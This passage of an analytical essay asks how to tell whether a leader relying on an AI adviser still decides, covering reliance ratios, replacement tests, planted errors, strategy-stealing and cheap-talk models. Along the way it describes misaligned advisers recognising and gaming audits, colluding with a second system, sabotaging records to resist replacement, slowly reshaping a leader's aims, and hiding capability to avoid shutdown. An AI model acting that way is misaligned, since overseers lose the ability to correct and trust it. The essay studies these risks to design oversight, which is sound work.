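Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate accepting good advice from rejecting bad advice. They use two ratios, both of which leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start:

- relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice
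- relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice.

If the president is initially wrong in ten cases where the system is right, and switches to its answer in nine of them, her relative AI reliance is 90%. If she is initially right in five cases where the system is wrong, and keeps her own answer in only one of them, her relative self-reliance is 20%. A leader who always accepts the system's advice scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and one who always ignores it scores the reverse.

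Schemmer and colleagues tried this with 200 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each person judged 16 reviews, saw the AI's verdict after each judgement and could then change their answer. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them. People who saw only the verdict corrected 30% of their wrong answers when the AI was right and kept 72% of their right answers when it was wrong.

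People kept 72% of their right answers and gave up the other 28%, almost the same as the 30% of wrong answers they gave up. They changed their minds about equally often whether the advice was good or bad, which suggests that they could not recognise wrong advice, although Schemmer and colleagues take the 72% as a sign that they could. A group that also saw which words had influenced the AI did a little better, giving up 39% of their wrong answers and 31% of their right ones.

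These ratios can't be calculated until the right answer is known, and leaders often have to wait for it. Orvia will know within days whether Tessel accepts an offer, but it may take thirty years to learn whether the treaty was wise, and even then part of the answer will depend on what Orvians value. Leaders also have no normal score to compare theirs with. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of this kind, 20 of them with novice participants, and found that researchers still hadn't agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance.

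### The replacement test

The replacement test comes closer to the counterfactual. It compares how much decisions change when someone replaces the leader with how much they change when someone replaces the AI model. Imagine that an auditor takes 200 decisions that Orvia's government made last year, with the briefs behind them, and has people make them again in an exercise. These results are invented:

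| What the auditor replaces | Decisions that change | Changes beyond the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | – |
| The president | 10 | 2 |
| The AI model | 70 | 62 |

Eight decisions change in a simple repeat, with the same president and the same model. AI systems often word the same brief differently on different days, and people are more cautious on some days than others. Without this figure, the second row would suggest that the president influences 10 decisions in 200. But a new president changes only two more decisions than a simple repeat does, and a gap that small could easily be luck. With samples of this size, her true influence could be anywhere from zero to about ten decisions. A new model changes 62 more decisions than a simple repeat does, which is far too many to be luck. If a simple repeat had changed 60 decisions, however, the 70 changed with a new model would have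 been very weak evidence of the model's influence.

The last row alone would not show that the president is a front. A better model might correct her facts and lead her to decisions that suit her aims better, just as someone who replaces a broken thermometer may dress differently but still chooses her own clothes. The result is worrying if the decisions both follow the model and hardly respond to the president.

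The result also depends on who replaces the president. A successor with the same aims would change few decisions even if the president had complete control. The auditor could check this by having both people decide a sample of the cases with only human staff. If they differ on four cases in ten without the system but on almost none with its advice, the system is probably overriding their differences. The new president must also be able to rewrite the system's instructions. Otherwise the old president's wishes would still be in force, and the auditor would mistake that influence for the model's. A similar problem arises if the replacement model is closely related to the old one, since both may give the same bad advice.

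No president will spare the time for a full test, because one run through 200 decisions takes fifty hours at fifteen minutes each. A former minister could stand in for the president, or the government could build a smaller version into the crisis exercises it already holds. Two ministers with different aims could each play the same crisis twice, once with each of two models. One minister could then repeat a run to show how much the results vary by chance.

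Archived decisions are easier to test, at least for the half of the test that replaces the model. An auditor can give last year's briefs to a different model overnight and count how many recommendations change. If 70 of 200 change, and the president accepts nearly every recommendation, most of those changes would probably have reached her final decisions. She might have resisted the new recommendations more than the old ones, though, and she can't decide an old case afresh because she remembers what she did.

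Outsiders can run a rougher test by comparing how a government's positions change after an election that replaces the leader but not the AI adviser with how they change after an update to the adviser's model under the same leader. If Orvia's negotiating positions hardly moved after such an election in March but shifted in the week after an update in June, outsiders would have reason to worry. Something else in June could have caused the shift, so they should look for the same pattern after several updates.

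A faction could cheat by choosing decisions on which any two models would agree, so someone outside the faction should draw the sample. A misaligned adviser that recognised the exercise could also cheat, by following each president's wishes closely until it was over. Auditors can make the exercise harder to recognise by mixing old briefs into an ordinary day's work.

### Signs that cost less

Before opening a brief, the president could write down her own answer in two sentences and leave the note with a clerk. This takes a few minutes and records the initial judgement that the other measures depend on. It would also show whether she had an opinion to record. But an aide could write the notes for her, or she could learn to guess what the system will recommend and write that. The system may also have influenced her already, if she read its summary that morning.

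The AI system must also have no access to the notes of leaders' first judgements. In some trials, *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* calculated the weight of advice from an opinion it had attributed to the participants. The formula gives a normal-looking result whether the first opinion is real or attributed, so an auditor who received doctored first judgements would not notice anything wrong in the figures.

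An inspector can test whether anyone examines the advice by planting a few errors in the briefs and recording how many the president or her staff stop. A reader who catches half of all errors would miss five in a row only about 3% of the time, so five are enough to expose a president who reads nothing, but too few to show which of two fairly careful presidents catches more. A modest score shouldn't be surprising, since *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that people overrode wrong AI advice 40% of the time when it came without an explanation and 38% of the time with one, a difference that could be chance.

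An inspector can also change what a document does. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) tested 360 people with an AI assistant that didn't simply carry out an instruction to cancel something. When the assistant openly resisted, fewer people finished the task, but the letters they sent did what the instruction required. When it supplied a letter asking for a suspension instead, 75% of people sent it, including 11 who reported that they still wanted to cancel. All of them had the final say over what to send. Yang therefore separates finishing a task from carrying out the decision behind it. A government could do the same by comparing the president's spoken instructions with the letters that leave her ministry.

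The main drawback of planted errors is that one could escape and reach Tessel, so the method can't be used in a real crisis. A faction can cheat by warning its leader that inspectors are at work. The adviser can also spoil the result by pointing out the error to her, as an honest adviser would. That would be good for Orvia but would make its president look more alert than she is. The method can't easily cover omissions either, since a president who notices a wrong catch figure may still miss an option that the brief left out.

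Questioning the president for an hour without the system would show whether she can defend her choice. An examiner could ask what she gave up to get the treaty, which alternative came closest and what news would make her cancel it. The interview is easy to arrange, though it may hurt her pride and the examiner needs access to secrets. The AI adviser can also rehearse her beforehand, since it can produce a hundred likely questions with good answers in a minute. Changing one of the facts in the middle of the interview would help, because she would then have to work out an answer she couldn't have memorised. Some capable leaders will still do badly, either because they explain themselves poorly or because they have sensibly left the details to a diplomat they trust.

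The ability to change supplier is one of the replacement options that Sienicki and Sienicki count in favour of people who delegate. A government can test it by running the foreign ministry for a week on a rival system, or on human staff alone, and recording what fails. The ministry must keep a second system ready and accept a slow week. Many factions would prefer to show an inspector the exit clause in their contract, which proves nothing if nobody has ever used it. The backup may also be the same model under another brand. A misaligned adviser could make leaving harder by keeping untidy records, so that any replacement starts badly and staff want the old system back. Even a real ability to leave is limited evidence that leaders still decide, because a president could change supplier every year and still be a front for each one.

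Outsiders can run the last of these checks without Orvia's permission. One group of forecasters studies the president's speeches, career and past votes. A second group gets the public facts and a copy of the model she uses. Both groups predict her next forty decisions. If the second group does much better, she may be a front for the model.

Both groups will predict the obvious decisions correctly, so only the decisions on which they disagree are informative. The model may also predict her decisions well for an innocent reason, such as having learned her aims from years of public statements. If the model has been writing her speeches, the comparison can instead understate its influence, because forecasters who study the speeches are studying the model too. Orvia could confuse outsiders by secretly using a different model from the one it announces, or by giving the model private instructions.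 The test takes a few weeks of forecasters' time, and Tessel's intelligence service has good reason to fund it.

### What if the adviser has shaped her aims?

All of this assumes that the president's wishes are her own. Suppose she took office wanting to protect Orvia's fishing villages. For three years her system highlighted stories about their decline, praised her when she spoke of modernisation and put the fishermen's letters at the end of the brief. She now sincerely wants to open all 100 grounds. If she wanted something else, the government would do something else, so by the definition she still decides.

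The replacement test could even make her case look reassuring, because it would count the adviser's influence as hers. A new president who had not spent three years with the system might make very different choices, which would suggest that the old president had a lot of influence. Replacing the model instead might change very little, because her aims no longer depend on it.

A leader's aims can be her own even if an adviser has influenced them. People get their aims from parents, teachers, books and colleagues, and a president who changes her mind because the cod are dying out has learned something. A better test is whether she would keep the new aim if she found out how she had acquired it. She could reasonably call the aim her own if she saw the three years of briefs beside the letters she never got to and still wanted to open the strait, but not if she felt cheated. But she can give this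 answer only after somebody has discovered what the system did.

On taking office, a leader could write a dated page on what she wants for the country and what she would refuse to trade away, add another each year, and keep them all where the AI system can't read or edit them. A change in her aims alone would prove nothing, because most leaders change in office. It would be more suspicious if the aims of ministers who use one system all changed in the same direction, while those of colleagues who use another system, or none, changed in other directions. The replacement test could also start earlier, by giving similar officials different models for a year and then comparing what they want. A government could try this with trainee diplomats, although results would come slowly and trainees may be easier to influence than presidents.

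The president's old statements shouldn't bind her, though. The assistants that Yang studied gave more weight to the picture of a person they had built up over earlier exchanges than to what the person was asking for now. A system that held her to the page she wrote on her first day would do the same.

An adviser can also narrow a leader's choices without arguing for anything. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, used a version of a famous puzzle in which someone can take one closed box or take a second box as well. Taking only the closed box makes sense mainly if you believe a predictor has already foreseen your choice and filled the box accordingly. People were more likely to do this when an AI had made the prediction than when it was random, and the effect was still detectable after the AI's predictions had repeatedly failed. A president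 whose system tells her each morning what she will probably decide might therefore stop considering the alternatives, and the forecast would already have influenced her first judgements.

### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

The largest study of real conversations, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), addresses a similar problem and shows how hard it is to measure. It examined about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It defines a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Deference alone doesn't count, so a patient who follows her doctor's advice is not disempowered if the treatment is what she would want.

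Since a transcript seldom shows what someone values, the researchers mainly looked for conversations in which such a distortion could easily happen. In a severe case, Claude might confirm a delusion, or a user might hand over one moral judgement after another. The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted.

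| What could be distorted | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | 0.01% to 0.076% | None detected |
| Actions | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 in the top left-hand category. The risk also varies by subject. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those on society and culture, but in less than 1% of those on software development. A leader's questions about what her country should want are probably more like the first two subjects.

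In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of approving ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs, while those with signs of regret got a lower share. A president's satisfaction with her AI adviser is therefore poor evidence that it serves her, especially if it has misled her about the facts.

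The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June. Sharma and colleagues note that this roughly coincided with new Claude models, but they don't attribute the rise to them. The people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot.

The most important finding for shaped aims is that the researchers detected no case in which somebody's value judgements had really been distorted. But their method could detect a distortion only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation, so it would overlook anyone whose aims had changed without their noticing. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they would have missed three years of slanted briefs even if every brief were in the data.

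The study also covers only one company's product, and two of its four authors worked for that company. Claude itself classified the conversations. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The users were ordinary consumers, so the study doesn't show how heads of government use chatbots. A rate per conversation is also hard to convert into a rate per person. At the average rate, someone who held twenty conversations a day for four years would have about fourteen with signs of a distorted belief, but the number might be zero for a sceptical user and much higher for a credulous one.

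### What is missing from the Grok case

Very little of this evidence exists for Trump's reported questions to Grok about capturing Maduro. Nobody has published how he expected Venezuelans to react before he asked. If he already thought they would cheer, Grok only confirmed his view, and there was no disagreement to measure. If he expected riots and then changed his mind, Grok's answer may have mattered a great deal. The order of his questions, or military plans dated before the meeting, might hint at what he expected.

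With the full text of the chats and the exact version of Grok, an investigator could run half of a replacement test by putting the same questions to that version a hundred times, and then to its competitors. The forecast was easy, so most chatbots would probably have made it too, and if so, using a different model would have changed nothing. An answer that only Grok gave would be more troubling, especially given its owner's interests.

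The public record helps a little with the other half. Trump was already ordering strikes on Venezuelan boats, so a forecaster who knew about his conduct but not about the chatbot might have given a raid reasonable odds. Grok's reported answer recommended nothing, so it would have been less useful for predicting what he would do. This is some evidence that Trump made his own decision, but the replacement test needs dozens of decisions rather than one.

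To judge what he would have done if Grok had predicted months of fighting, investigators would have to ask the people who discussed Venezuela with him before and after that meeting whether he had seemed unsure.

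## Can a faction depend on AI advisers and still set its own course?

A faction can leave most of its planning to AI advisers and still set its own course if the advisers are faithful. If nobody knows whether they are, the faction's leaders need safeguards, and most safeguards take time or money that a careless rival would save.

### The case for delegating heavily

A president relies on diplomats to draft treaties, scientists to count cod and clerks to read fishermen's letters. People still say that she governs, because these officials work towards what she wants. If a faithful AI adviser replaced them, its work would still serve her aims.

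Depending on AI advisers could even give the president of Orvia control she never had. With human staff, she hears from the fishing villages through a ministry that has its own views about them. A faithful system could read every letter, compare the ministry's figures with the harbour records, and tell her which of her instructions officials had quietly dropped. In the worked example on checking advice, she did much better with such a system than with human staff, although she looked into far fewer questions herself.

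Leaders also have a selfish reason to make sure they stay in control. Critics of Kulveit and colleagues argue that presidents and shareholders like having power, so before they reorganise a ministry or company around AI, they will ask an AI system whether the change would leave them powerless. Asking takes a minute, so competition can hardly prevent it. Acting on the answer may be harder, because a prime minister who can keep control only by governing more slowly may expect to lose office to a rival who promises speed.

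### Can people copy whatever a rival AI does?

A faithful adviser would be little use to Orvia if unfaithful ones always won. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) gives a reason to think they wouldn't. The assumption is that whatever strategy a misaligned AI uses to gain influence over the long-run future, people with aligned AI and similar resources can use an equivalent one and gain about as much. Under this assumption, misaligned systems that start with 1% of the world's computers, land and money should end up with about 1% of the influence.

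The argument rests on symmetry. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* imagines an investor with a million dollars who accidentally gives $100,000 to a competing hedge fund. He can split the remaining $900,000 among nine funds and have each copy the competitor. Each should do about as well as the competitor, so he keeps about 90% of the combined money, however clever the competitor is. Without copying, slower growth would shrink his share. If two investors start with $50 each, and one doubles his money every year while the other triples hers, the first has less than 2% of their combined wealth after ten years.

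The president of Orvia doesn't need to understand the winning strategy. Her system can pursue it for her and keep the gains available for whatever she decides later, which Christiano calls flexible influence. A misaligned system would seek much the same ports, money and computers, so hers can compete for them just as hard.

Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. Alignment may make a system slower or less capable, because people have to be able to supervise it. People are also physically fragile. A misaligned system could start a pandemic or ruin the harvest, and people couldn't do the same to a machine. People quarrel with one another and obey laws and customs that a machine might ignore. Many also care more about next year than about the next century, so they spend resources that a more patient rival would invest. Christiano expects this impatience to give the rival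 a one-time advantage that doesn't keep growing.

He is particularly worried about people who give their resources to a misaligned system because it seemed like a good idea at the time. A front does this. Orvia's ports would count towards the rival's share, even though the president believed she was using them for Orvia.

Christiano still considers the assumption a useful approximation, but some readers have concluded from the same list of exceptions that it is more or less false. Much depends on whether faithfulness delays a faction once or slows its growth every year. If Orvia needs an extra month to make its system trustworthy, it loses a month. If faithfulness instead reduces its growth from 10% a year to 9%, and it starts level with a rival that grows at 10%, its share of their combined wealth will fall from 50% to 39% in fifty years and keep falling.

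*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models the ongoing enforcement needed to keep misaligned AI systems from taking over. In the model, AI systems grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned systems leave a share to humans and misaligned ones don't, so the misaligned ones take over unless the expected penalty is at least as large as that share. If aligned systems leave people 10%, and the authorities catch a misaligned system one time in five, the penalty must take at least half of its resources. People would have to keep enforcing the penalty for as long as the systems competed. They would also do best to make binding agreements early, while they still have leverage, because later they might have to bind a system smart enough to evade enforcement.

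This result depends on the aligned systems handing over the humans' share as they go. Under Christiano's assumption, a faithful system could invest nearly everything now and let people decide later how to use it. Each year it would need to set aside only enough to keep people alive and in charge, which might be a small share of a very rich economy. But waiting doesn't help against a rival that wants only to expand and will use up resources to expand slightly faster. A faithful system can't copy that strategy without destroying what its people hoped to use.

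In the comments on Christiano's post, the researcher Wei Dai raised a problem that also applies to advisers. If a system defers to the president's mistakes, it will lose ground to a rival that doesn't have to, but if it overrides them, she hardly controls it. Christiano answered that he has in mind broad instructions, such as to make her money and make sure she stays in control of it, rather than specific orders such as to start a car company. But he also accepts that she may be unable to tell whether she is in control, so the system must act on what she would conclude if she understood the situation. A misaligned system would claim to be doing this even though it wasn't.

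### What can she learn from a biased adviser?

Suppose the president knows that her system's goals differ slightly from her own. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies this problem with a model of "cheap talk", which is advice that is no burden to give and that the listener cannot verify.

In an Orvian version, the best number of fishing grounds to open, by the president's own standards, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Only the system has this number, and it always aims for ten more. If she believed its figures, it would add ten to each, and if she then subtracted ten to correct for this, it would add twenty, so she would soon learn nothing from precise figures.

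She can still learn something from vague advice. Suppose the system says only "few" or "many", and she opens 15 grounds if it says "few" and 65 if it says "many". If the best number is 30, the system would prefer 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so either word serves its preference equally well. Below 30 it would rather say "few", and above 30, "many". She can therefore believe both words, but she learns only whether the best number is above or below 30.

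The further the AI adviser's aims are from the faction's, the fewer distinct messages it can credibly send. The typical error in the table is the square root of the average squared distance from the best number.

| Extra grounds the system wants | Messages it can credibly send | Typical error if she listens, then decides | Typical error if the system decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 13 | 5 |
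| 10 | 2 | 18 | 10 |
| 25 | 1, which tells her nothing | 29 | 23 |

In every row, she does better by letting the system decide. When she keeps the decision, the system has to give vaguer advice, which hurts her results more than its bias does. She can do better still by letting the system decide within a limit. In the last row, forbidding it to open more than 75 grounds lowers the typical error from 23 to 20.

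This is a good argument for delegating to an imperfect adviser only if the president knows roughly how biased it is, and she doesn't know that when the system is newly installed. Suppose the system would open all 100 grounds whatever the best number is. If she lets it decide, the typical error is 58 grounds, twice what it would be if she ignored the system and opened 50.

### Does a second adviser help?

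*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) adds a second expert who also knows the answer and speaks after hearing the first. The listener gains nothing by consulting both if they are biased in the same direction, but does gain if they are biased in opposite directions. If the system recommends 60 grounds and the best number is 50, an adviser who would like 40 has a reason to object, but one who would like 65 does not. Even experts with opposite biases don't reveal everything in one round, though they may if the first can reply to the second.

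The second expert must know as much as the first, so the obvious choice is another AI system. But if similar training has given both systems the same bias, the president again hears only one side.

Similar training is also a problem when neither system is biased. Suppose each is wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions. If half of each system's mistakes come from a flaw they share, both are wrong on about 5%. A president who takes their agreement as independent confirmation would be misled about five times as often as she expected. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that models of mixed human and AI societies typically assume that the artificial agents are independent, but real ones may coordinate or belong to the same company.

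A second adviser secretly allied with the first could be worse than none. It could object to three harmless clauses every week, and the president would conclude that the two were rivals. Their disagreements are evidence of independence only if they stop the first system from getting something it wants. She could test for an alliance by giving the second system briefs with the same planted errors, some written by people and some by the first system. If it catches the errors in the human briefs but misses them in the others, she should stop relying on it. A clerk would first need to rewrite all the briefs in one style, or the second system might recognise its ally's work.

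A human critic may be easier to use, even if he is slower. The president already knows which way the head of the fishermen's union leans. If she gives him the catch data and a week to study it, he can object when the system exaggerates, and the system can answer him.

### What would the safeguards cost?

Keeping a human staff that can plan without AI is probably the most burdensome safeguard. On the earlier figures, having people handle one decision in ten unaided would lower the president's expected result by about 0.03. If this stopped their skills from fading, going back to human advice would give her 0.58 instead of 0.36. That gain would offset the loss if she expected to need the staff in about one year out of eight. Many governments would think that expectation too pessimistic, and would practise less or not at all.

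The US Naval Academy took this kind of precaution in 2015, when it went back to teaching navigation by the stars so that officers could manage without satellites. *human empowerment in an ai society* similarly recommends that organisations with standard procedures keep enough flexibility to fall back on human judgement in unusual cases. AI companies seem instead to be becoming more dependent on AI, since agents already do most of the research work at some of them.

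Independent models cost less than a second staff, but the faction has to pay for two systems and share its secrets with two suppliers. The second system may also be weaker. The Pentagon has several suppliers, but that doesn't show that any commander asks two models the same question before acting.

Taking time for review does little harm when nobody else is waiting, but it can lose a deal if Tessel answers within the hour. The president could reserve review time for decisions that are hard to undo, or agree with Tessel that each side's offers will stay open for at least three days. The near-boarding of the Chinese ship suggests that armed forces don't reliably take time for review.

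A week's delay also achieves nothing if the leader still can't understand the plan at the end of it. In 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano imagines an AI that justifies its design for a particle accelerator with an impenetrable argument about physics. People can approve the design and see whether the results are good, or refuse and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do. A leader who signs only what she understands repeatedly gives up things her AI could do.

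Writing down her aims before she asks for advice takes perhaps an hour, and the main risk is that Tessel steals the page. It is also the safeguard with the best evidence of present use, since people at the leading AI companies still set the broad direction of research that AI agents carry out. The aims have to be specific enough that the system could fail to meet them. Almost any treaty is compatible with "a prosperous Orvia", but a harbour master can check an aim such as "no village loses more than a fifth of its boats".

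Reversible decisions make a biased adviser less dangerous, but they are worth less to the other side. Tessel's fishermen won't buy new boats for a licence that lasts one year, so Tessel will offer less for it. Even so, fishing agreements often have a time limit. The Brexit deal gave European boats access to British waters until 2026, and in 2025 the two sides agreed to extend that access to 2038. Some decisions can't be made reversible, such as going to war or fishing a stock until it collapses.

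Somebody must also want to reverse the decision. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, which models firms that let AI choose their business plans, asks whether people would disturb a strategy that had stopped changing but still made high profits. They might be able to step in but have no reason to. The threat of being switched off can also make an AI less open. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* finds that even an aligned AI will hide its ability if it values continuing to run and expects people to switch it off when they learn how capable it is.

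Most factions can sensibly start by writing down their aims and setting time limits on agreements. These measures take little effort and don't require anyone to outthink the adviser. A country whose rival may attack within minutes is less able to use them, yet it has the most to fear from a bad adviser.

### Are good results enough?

A leader might get everything she wants from an adviser and still lose the ability to think for herself. In Scott Alexander's story "The Whispering Earring" (2012), published in *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism*, a magic earring first tells its wearer to take it off. If the wearer refuses, it never repeats this warning, and its advice is then always better than what the wearer would have thought of. It aims only at the wearer's own happiness. It starts by advising on major decisions, then on small ones such as breakfast, and eventually directs individual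 muscles. The wearers become rich and much loved, and none of the 274 on record regretted following its advice. After they die, priests find that the thinking parts of their brains have wasted away.

The earring in the story is never wrong and pursues no goals but the wearer's, so the usual reasons to distrust an adviser don't apply. One reader commented that it hardly mattered who was living such a good life. Alexander asked whether the reader would swallow a worm that ate his brain, adopted his goals and lived the same life better.

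People have since applied the story to chatbots. The essay *sadly the whispering earring* describes a couple of very productive months using Claude as an enhanced diary, and compares this to winning by cheating. A reply, *contra the usual interpretation of the whispering earring*, says that people often mistake friction for agency. Someone who takes medicine for an attention disorder gets more of what he already wanted done, and few would say he has betrayed himself. The reply also argues that wearers who kept the earring on after its honest warning had in some sense consented. A commenter answered that if the chess champion Magnus Carlsen copied the moves of the program Stockfish, he would win more games but play less chess.

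That is a good objection in chess, where playing is much of the point, but mostly not in government. Fishermen want fish and a decent income, and they wouldn't prefer a worse treaty just because the president had written it herself. Some political decisions are more like chess, though. When Orvia's parliament debates whether to keep its remotest villages alive, its members partly find out what they care about by arguing. An adviser that supplied the answer beforehand would have to guess at a preference that didn't fully exist yet.

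Agency also has practical value. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux describes it as the capacity that lets people set and pursue all their other values. If Orvians lost it while the treaty was going well, they might not notice until they wanted something new and couldn't get it.

Choosing a trustworthy adviser can itself be a very important decision. A president who tests several systems, picks one and tells it what she wants has influenced thousands of later choices, much as a patient does when she chooses a surgeon. This works as long as she can choose again. The earring's wearers couldn't, because by the end too little of their brains was left for them to reconsider. Another commenter on Alexander's story proposed wearing it only a day or two a week, and taking it off for a month if it ever recommended something for no plausible reason. He would miss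 some good advice but still be able to stop wearing it.

A president also chooses for people who never agreed to the adviser. *Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025) points out that nearly everyone already lives under institutions they don't control, so being governed by AI might change little for them. A single fisherman has almost no influence over the treaty today, but he and his neighbours can vote the president out. That protects him only if her successor can change what the adviser does.

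Leaders can therefore give up control of individual moves and keep control of the broad aim. Suppose the president tells her system to keep the fishing villages alive. It trades some fishing grounds to Tessel, builds hatcheries and signs an agreement with a third country, for reasons she only half follows, and ten years later the villages are thriving. Her successor then decides that the gas under the seabed matters more. If the system changes its plans to suit him, Orvia has been setting its own course all along. If he can't get it to change them, the villages did well only because the system's goals happened to match the president's.
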